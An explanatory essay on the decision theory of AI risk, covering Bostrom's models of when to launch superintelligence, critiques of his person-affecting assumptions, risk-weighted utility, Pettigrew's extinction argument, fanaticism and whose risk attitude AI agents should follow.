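Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* perspective, counting only the interests of people who are alive now. An *impersonal* perspective would also count everyone who might live in the future. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover the impersonal perspective too but left it out for length. He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

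### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence today or never do. Without it, they have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine lowers everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

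(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if *x* is below about 97.1%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33.3%.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that a share *m* of the population dies each year and that launching now would carry a risk *P* of killing everyone. Those who die during a year's delay lose a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. Everyone else gains whatever the year's research takes off the risk. So waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the risk by more than

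*m* × (1 − *P*)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.8% × 0.8 = 0.64 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of research would lower the risk to 19%, but not if it would lower it only to 19.5%.

Bostrom uses a higher death rate. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, and for people to have 40 years left on average, that chance must be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The break-even point at a risk of 20% is then about 1.9 percentage points. (This also allows for the small benefit of being alive during the year of waiting.) He assumes that research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and finds that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

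*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *P** is 18.6%, slightly worse than the odds in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there. These are some of his results:

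| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

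When safety research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and when it is very slow, they gain little by waiting. The longest delays come in between, and only when the starting risk is high. (For a starting risk of 95% and a yearly fall of 1%, Bostrom's table also gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.4.)

### Impatience, better lives and caution

The first feature Bostrom adds to the model is a *discount rate*, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years now, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18. Discounting makes the potential gain much smaller, so people should accept less risk and usually wait longer.

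Next, he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours launching earlier. Finally, he allows for the fact that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it at once. He does this with a *concave* utility function, under which each extra year adds less than the one before:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here *x* is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, and a higher γ means more caution. Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. The waits in the table below are his and assume a risk that falls by 10% a year. The second column follows from his formulas and gives the highest risk people should accept if the only alternative is never to launch. Each row keeps the features of the rows above it.

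| Model | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| With caution (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A γ of 0.26 represents only mild caution. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin toss but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling the discounted value of the rest of their life. Other ways of modelling caution, such as risk-weighted utility, give extra weight to the worst outcomes and could lead to longer delays.

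Many theories of social welfare give priority to the worse off, so a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. Bostrom discusses this without a numerical model and concludes that it probably favours an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them can't wait long.

He considers one view with the opposite implication. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer brings little further benefit, so the young would have the most to lose from an early launch and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom thinks this view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining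 year for excellent health.

### A fast approach and a short pause

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that people could launch at any time. Nobody can launch yet, so Bostrom separates the time until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. He does not define AGI exactly. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, then to slow down again after they solve the easier problems.

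In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available today, and the risk of launching it falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, it drops to 13.9% after 3.6 months and 10.5% a year later. Waiting another year would lower it by only about half a percentage point, to 9.9%. To justify that wait, the risk would have to fall by about 0.7 points at the actual death rate, or 2.2 at the rate Bostrom assumes, so the best time to launch is after 1.3 years. His fuller model, which includes discounting, better lives and caution, gives the same result.

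This also explains why Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly. Suppose AGI will arrive in five years by default, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The burst of progress follows whenever AGI arrives, so arriving a year earlier loses only one year of slow progress. With a starting risk of 20%, that makes the eventual launch riskier by about half a percentage point, which is a smaller loss than another year of deaths. In Bostrom's model, if people could choose when AGI arrived, they should build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The same is true at a starting risk of 50%, but at 80% they should let AGI arrive on schedule and then wait another 2.2 years.

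Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that if people can test the system, they should not fix the length of the pause in advance. In one scenario, without tests, the best plan is to launch 1.5 years after AGI arrives, at an average risk of 15.1%. With tests, people launch after 3 years on average, at a risk of 11.5%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch sooner when the results are good. This approach works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

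### What Bostrom says about policy

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the timing of AI, and attempts to change it have other effects. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, making AI progress much more sudden afterwards. A pause could also come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered, or it could become permanent.

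How a pause comes about also matters. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and lasting too long. An international ban might avoid some of these problems if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

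Some readers on the forum thought this list was one-sided. One argued that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but that this was no longer a serious worry in 2026. Bostrom mentions possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research, but gives them much less space.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a wait of about eight months, changes a great deal under different assumptions. The following figures come from recalculating the simplest model with one change at a time:

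| Change to the simplest model | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People live a million years after launch | 5 months | 19.2% |
| People live 60 years after launch | 10.8 years | 6.4% |
| 0.8% of people die each year before launch | 10.8 years | 6.4% |
| People give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations | 10.9 years | 6.4% |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 0.9% |

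Using a million years instead of 1,400 makes little difference here, because 1,400 is already so much longer than 40. One reader had complained that 1,400 was arbitrary and that a million would have favoured immediate launch in all but extreme cases. The recommended wait depends on whether superintelligence would extend life by centuries or by a few decades. If it added only 20 years, people should wait almost eleven years instead of eight months.

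The death rate matters just as much. Bostrom's 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it overstates deaths in the first few years about threefold, since most people alive today are not yet old. It therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay. The 10.8 years in the table is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the true figure is much closer to ten years than to eight months. A lower death rate also weakens the case for a fast approach. In the scenario where AGI arrives in five years with a starting risk of 50%, taking an extra year to reach it lowers the eventual risk by about 1.3 percentage points. By the simple rule, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 1.8 points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but by only 0.6 at the actual one, so there would be no reason to hurry.

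Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, so Bostrom considers what would happen if medical advances cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch of superintelligence. If AGI is available today and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Critics on the forum objected that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people now alive, but noted that it had been slow so far.

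In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Several readers pointed out that a superintelligence, or people who controlled one, might keep others alive in terrible conditions. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model would be about 49% instead of 97%. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher probability of building such a system.

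### Future generations

The most common objection is that Bostrom ignores people who don't exist yet. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the deaths of individuals during a delay no longer count against waiting. The only reason left not to wait is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first. The yearly probability of such an extinction replaces *m* in the break-even rule. If that probability is 0.1% and the risk from AI is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.08 percentage points, an eighth of the earlier figure.

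Waiting forever still isn't the answer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, modelled this choice between risks and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which fits the difference between the two perspectives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to other threats, but tends to increase it if AI is relatively safe, because superintelligence could protect people from those threats.

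Even modest concern for future generations changes the result. One reader on the forum modified the simplest model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost eleven years, which would cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the paper shocked him because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing existential risk and had helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can answer charges of recklessness by saying that the conclusions follow from one perspective and aren't his recommendations. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to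 publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later.

When forum critics made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out separately what each part implies. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective, which he considers even further than the person-affecting view from how governments make decisions. His reason is that governments spend much more on the people they govern now than on people in the distant future. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

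The critic's distinction matters because the eight-month wait depends on complete indifference to future people. Bostrom states this restriction in his title, abstract and introduction, but some of his most quotable sentences, such as the comparison with surgery, don't repeat it. A reader could easily take them as all-things-considered advice.

### The planner and the people at risk

In Bostrom's models, a single planner chooses for everyone by adding up expected years of life, whereas a patient usually decides for himself whether to have a risky operation. Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. By the break-even rule, someone with a 10% chance of dying within a year should accept a one-year delay only if it would lower that risk by more than 8 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of less than a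 tenth of a point would be enough to justify waiting, so alower limit averaged between the two could be wrong for both.

Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that the models represent what people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of everyone being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%. A planner who overrode them for their own good would be acting paternalistically.

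Bostrom replied on the forum that people do have preferences that the models leave out, and that he had discussed one of them, concern for family. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This doesn't answer the point about consent, because people could have exactly the preferences he assumes and still object to someone else taking the risk on their behalf.

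Another objection concerns how the models treat a shared risk. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that would die, so a 20% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people. A forum critic argued that almost nobody would accept a plan to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, a 20% chance that everyone dies is worse than that plan, since it could leave no survivors.

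Bostrom answered that the now-or-never model wasn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more considerations. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would give them a reason to think the certain deaths are worse. The critic replied that the later models can still lead to a launch at a high risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the simplest timing model is when the risk reaches 32%.

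### Economic growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones compared the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, and a planner who wants to maximise total utility decides how long to keep using it. The main benefit is higher consumption, and the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

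A simple example shows how heavily the stopping time depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which ends when people switch it off. A year of life is currently worth about six times what people consume in it. The planner should switch off the AI once that ratio reaches ten, because a 1% chance of losing everything then outweighs a 10% rise in consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years. The cumulative extinction risk by then is 33%, and people are about 55 times richer if they survive. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of consumption, the planner stops after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%.

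Rich people have little use for more money but still value staying alive, so they should be less willing to risk extinction for growth. When Jones allows AI to lower death rates as well, the planner can tolerate a much higher total risk of extinction, because the benefit and the risk are then both measured in years of life. Houlden later extends the model to include growth without AI and the progress in safety that a pause might bring.

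In both models, therefore, longer lives are the reason to take a large risk. Bostrom's planner accepts one because superintelligence is supposed to give people centuries of extra life, and Jones's planner accepts much more risk when AI reduces mortality. Someone who expects AI to make people much richer but not much longer-lived should accept far less risk than most of Bostrom's tables suggest.

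## Risk aversion and very small probabilities of catastrophe

Bostrom's planner and Jones's planner both maximise expected utility. Bostrom makes his more cautious by assuming that each extra year of life adds less utility than the one before, but the planner still multiplies every utility by its probability. Some philosophers think a reasonable person could agree with all the numbers in such a model and still refuse the gamble because the worst outcome is so bad. Others worry that when a planner maximises expected utility, a tiny probability can determine the choice if the stakes are large enough.

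### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Suppose a company can go ahead with a project or hold back. Going ahead yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.9 and −500 with probability 0.1, and holding back yields 0. The expected utility of going ahead is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 40, so an agent that maximises expected utility goes ahead. The −500 already reflects how bad the loss would be, so someone who still wants to hold back needs a rule other than maximising expected utility.

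The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed one, *risk-weighted expected utility*. The agent starts with the worst outcome an act could have and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the formula, which for outcomes ranked from worst (*u*₁) to best (*u*ₙ) is

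REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

Here *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, and so on. The risk function *r* turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, and never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is averse to risk, and going ahead is worth

−500 + 0.9² × 600 = −14

so the agent holds back. Squaring raises the weight of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.19. With other powers of *p*, the choice changes once the exponent is above about 1.73.

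The theory can explain a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and people choose first between A and B and then between C and D:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

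People tend to prefer B to A but C to D. Under the independence axiom, anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C, because tickets 1 to 89 pay the same within each pair, and the other tickets pay the same in A as in C and the same in B as in D. An agent that squares probabilities can have the usual preferences. If $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much to it as $1 million, B scores 1 and A scores 0.983, while C scores 0.0130 and D scores 0.0121.

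Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is rational. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argued that only agents that maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak (2020) replied to them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Agents that violate independence are also vulnerable to money pumps, as Thornley concedes about his neutral agents. But this is a weak reason for a government to ignore its risk aversion in a single irreversible decision, since nobody is likely to offer it the series of trades that a money pump requires.

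### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Risk aversion might seem bound to favour efforts to prevent human extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it can do the opposite when combined with a theory of value that many longtermists accept. In his model, the value of a future is the total happiness in it minus the total suffering, measured in years of extremely happy life:

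| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

A donor can give either to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or to one that raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction adds about a billion happy years in expectation, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one.

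Now suppose the donor is moderately averse to risk, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5. They would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35. The weight of the happy future drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now counts for almost five times as much as the happy one. Reducing the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely, so by these standards the donor does better to increase that risk.

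So far, the argument applies only to donors who are themselves averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight roped climbers on a dangerous mountain. The leader must decide for the group whether to go on, knowing that five would accept the risk of serious injury and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious. Many people are cautious about risk, and he expects future people to be similar, so even a donor who isn't cautious may have to choose as if she were.

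Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the theory of value or the moral theory behind it, and says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw.

### What the argument assumes about bad futures

The argument works only if some possible future is worse than extinction. Otherwise, preventing extinction would only move probability from the worst outcome to better ones, and no degree of risk aversion could count against that. The miserable future must also be bad enough and likely enough. Recalculating Pettigrew's example shows that a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would go back to preventing extinction if the miserable future were less than about 41% as bad as the happy one is good, or if its probability were below about 1 in 24 million.

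The result also depends on the happy future's probability, because a convex risk function (one that rises more and more steeply, like *p*²) shrinks small chances of a very good outcome much more than large ones. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, the happy one would still be a hundred times as likely, but the donor would favour extinction only if the exponent were above about 3, compared with about 1.4 in Pettigrew's example. According to Mogensen, Buchak suggests that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the outcomes about five times the weight of the better half, but not much more. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, so a donor at that limit would still want to prevent extinction in this case.

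Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the probability of extinction, and under a wide range of assumptions about how much a donation achieves. It is less secure if art, science and other achievements add value to the happy future beyond the pleasure they give. With an exponent of 1.5, it holds only if they multiply the value of that future by no more than about 2.5. The result is also less secure if both charities spend some of the money on making good futures more likely relative to miserable ones.

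In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue that someone who fears a miserable future could work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, instead of hastening extinction. For any given reduction in the probability of a miserable future, it is better to make good or middling futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also argue that people would not bring about extinction voluntarily, so attempts to hasten it could themselves make a miserable future more likely. They do not dispute the decision theory, only the conclusion that it recommends hastening extinction. In AI safety, risk aversion would then favour work to stop a small group from using AI to gain permanent control over everyone else.

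### Choosing for people who don't exist yet

In the case of the climbers, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will think the leader should turn back, but think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this better. That duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. If this explanation is right, the example doesn't support giving special weight to the cautious. The duty would still be a reason to object to a risky launch of superintelligence without public consent.

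Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk supports a different calculation from Pettigrew's. His example is a two-person version of the Allais lottery, but a coin toss makes the same point. Suppose Ann is risk-averse and squares the probability of winning, while Bob is risk-neutral. Under one plan, Ann gets 4 units of welfare for certain, while Bob gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The other plan swaps their positions. Both prefer the first plan, because the gamble is worth 2.5 to Ann and 5 to Bob, compared with 4 for certain. But total welfare is 14 after heads and 4 after tails under either plan, so someone who applies a shared attitude to risk to total welfare has no reason to choose the plan that Ann and Bob both prefer.

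Mogensen thinks that respecting the people a plan might affect means working out how good the plan is for each of them and then combining the results. This is impossible for someone who will exist in only some of the possible futures, because it makes no sense to ask how good the plan as a whole is for that person. Choices that change the risk of extinction raise this problem because they affect whether future people will exist.

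Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise the related problem that a choice can affect which attitudes to risk people will have. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her settled thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life but would dislike risk. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life but would like risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk would have favoured having the other one. These objections don't undermine Pettigrew's argument about risk-averse donors, but they make it hard to extend that argument to everyone.

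### Fanaticism

Unlikely outcomes cause another problem for expected utility. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ has an expected value of 1,000, so an agent that maximises expected value gives up a guaranteed 100 for it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. Philosophers call the general view *fanaticism*. Jeffrey Russell defines it in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) as the view that any good outcome is worth giving up for some tiny chance of a large enough prize, and any bad outcome is preferable to some tiny chance of a terrible enough disaster.

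Buchak's rule doesn't avoid fanaticism. An agent that squares probabilities would not give up one unit of utility for a one-in-a-trillion chance of gaining 10¹⁵ units, because it values that chance at only a billionth of a unit. But it would give up one unit for the same chance of gaining 10²⁷, which it values at 1,000. If every positive probability has some weight and utility has no upper limit, there is always a prize large enough to make the agent accept such a gamble. Risk aversion also makes an agent more sensitive to remote disasters. An agent that maximises expected utility would give up at most 1,000 units to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵, while one that squares probabilities would give up about 2,000.

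Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent is guaranteed a payoff of 100 and is offered a 99% chance of 1,000 instead, then a 98.01% chance of 10,000. Each further swap multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.99. Every swap looks attractive, but after 2,750 of them the agent has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning anything.

Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of something far better. A *timid* theory permits passing up a gain of any size to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory rejects the transitivity axiom. Suppose an agent is offered a series of swaps, each for a much larger payoff at a slightly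 lower probability. The agent can follow a reckless theory and accept the last gamble, follow a timid one and refuse one of the attractive offers, or follow a non-transitive one and say that each swap was an improvement but the whole series was not.

One timid theory caps utility. If the cap is a million, a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything is worth at most a millionth of a unit. But an agent that already has 999,999 for certain will refuse every gamble with more than a one-in-a-million risk of leaving it with nothing, however large the prize. Summarizing the paradox, Francis points out that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.

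*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Harris illustrates fanaticism with a donor who has £1,500. She can give it to a charity that distributes malaria nets, which will probably save a life, or to a project to simulate brains, which is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would fund the simulations because they would allow so much life if they worked that their expected value is higher.

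Some of Wilkinson's objections to the alternatives to fanaticism concern events the choice can't affect. If utility levels off as the total amount of good in the world rises, the value of any extra good depends on how much there has already been. Whether a donor should take a long shot could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Someone who rejects fanaticism may also fail to rank two gambles the way she knows she would if she learned more.

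Russell finds neither Wilkinson's argument about learning more nor a similar argument by Beckstead and Thomas about space and time persuasive, and says that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. A well-known gamble shows how they can conflict. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 and doubles with every extra toss. The gamble has infinite expected value, so an agent that maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value would trade any prize it won, plus a fee, for a new ticket. It knows this before playing. If it should already prefer what it knows it will prefer later, it should now prefer a new ticket minus the fee to the ticket it has. But the two tickets are identical apart from the fee, so it prefers the one it has. The fanatic therefore violates the same principle that the argument uses against other views.

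### Whether arguments about AI risk are fanatical

Critics often say that the case for work on existential risk relies on tiny probabilities. According to a forum summary of Wilkinson's paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend a strong form of longtermism, consider this one of the best objections to their view. For AI, it matters whether the tiny probability is the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that one person's work will prevent it.

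The chance of a catastrophe need not be tiny. The lowest starting risk in Bostrom's main table is 5%. Pettigrew cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of extinction from all causes, and an August 2022 estimate of one in fifty from the forecasting site Metaculus. Someone who thinks these figures are far too high disagrees about the evidence and doesn't need a special rule for tiny probabilities.

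One person's effect on that chance is usually much smaller. Suppose 10,000 researchers could together lower the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 5% to 4%. On average, each lowers it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that still saves 8,000 lives per researcher in expectation, without counting future generations. If all the researchers ignored a one-in-a-million chance as too small to matter, they would forgo the whole one-point reduction in risk, or 80 million lives in expectation. A government deciding whether to fund all the researchers can consider their combined effect, so it can reject fanaticism and still fund the work. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism either.

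The charge is stronger when most of the value lies in the distant future. In Pettigrew's model, the donation to prevent extinction raises the probability of the long happy future by only about one in ten billion, and this accounts for nearly all of the donation's expected value. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such calculations often exaggerate the benefit. For example, they leave out background risk, the chance that something else will destroy humanity later. If that chance were 20% in every century, humanity would survive an average of only about four more centuries after avoiding an AI catastrophe in this one, rather than a billion years. Correcting the mistake lowers the estimated value of preventing a catastrophe but hardly affects the 8,000 present lives in the example.

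Risk aversion can support or undermine this kind of work, depending on its object. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes aversion to the worst states of the world from aversion to making no difference or doing harm. Suppose a researcher squares probabilities. If she applies this to how the world turns out, lowering a 5% risk by one in a million counts for as much as saving about 15,200 lives for certain. If she applies it to the difference she makes, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people counts for as much as saving 0.008 of a life, and she would do better to buy malaria nets. The second attitude leads to the problem with the 10,000 researchers, because each can avoid a wasted career but together they leave the world in more danger.

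### Whose attitude to risk an AI should copy

Designers of AI systems that will impose small risks many times must decide whose attitude to risk the systems should follow. An artificial agent that makes decisions on people's behalf could act for the individual user, or for the designers and regulators who can control many such agents at once. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*, and argues that the two groups can reasonably want the agent to take different attitudes to risk.

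In one of Thoma's cases, an artificial rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody at the second. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at the first and 1.5 at the second, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Squaring the probabilities also favours the first, because the second is then worth only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

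Suppose a designer has to set a rule for 100 such choices, whose outcomes are independent. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks always choosing the first would be unreasonably cautious. A designer who squared probabilities would agree if she did so over the whole series, since the riskier rule would then be worth about 141. So the user and the designer can have the same attitude to risk and still want the AI to behave differently.

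Her other case involves a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that two people in another car will die. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such choices, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. (Squaring doesn't produce the drivers' preference, because it nearly doubles the weight of both risks.)

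In textbook AI design, agents maximise the expected value of their objective. Thoma points out that this makes them risk-neutral and so tacitly adopts the designer's point of view. An agent that acted for its user could instead have adjustable risk settings, or use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when the user's is unknown. This would respect reasonable disagreement about risk, but if many users were cautious, more people would almost certainly die. Agents that act for the designer avoid those deaths but give companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make. It also seems unfair to hold a user responsible when her self-driving car takes a risk she would have refused.

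Thoma notes that her argument for neutrality depends on the outcomes being independent, but copies of one AI system may share the same flaw. Suppose a single unknown fact about the system's estimates decides whether all 100 risky rescues succeed or all fail. The riskier rule then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Its expected value is still 150, but squaring the probability reduces its value to 75, less than the 100 people the safe rule is certain to save. A risk-averse designer would now make the same choice as the cautious coordinator. A catastrophe that ends the series also leaves no later successes to make up for it, so the advantage of being risk-neutral across many small choices doesn't justify being risk-neutral about catastrophe.

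## Choosing AI policy without agreed probabilities

Risk aversion, in Buchak's sense, is an attitude towards gambles whose probabilities are known. A government deciding whether to allow a powerful AI system may have no agreed probabilities. Its advisers may each be confident but disagree about whether alignment (giving an AI system the goals its developers intend) will be easy or hard, with no track record to settle the matter. Under this kind of deep uncertainty, the choice of decision rule can matter as much as the evidence.

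### Three rules and one table

Suppose the government has three options. It can let a company proceed with its system, require a staged release in which access widens step by step, or halt the project. The utilities below are only illustrative:

| Policy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Staged release | 70 | 30 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 |

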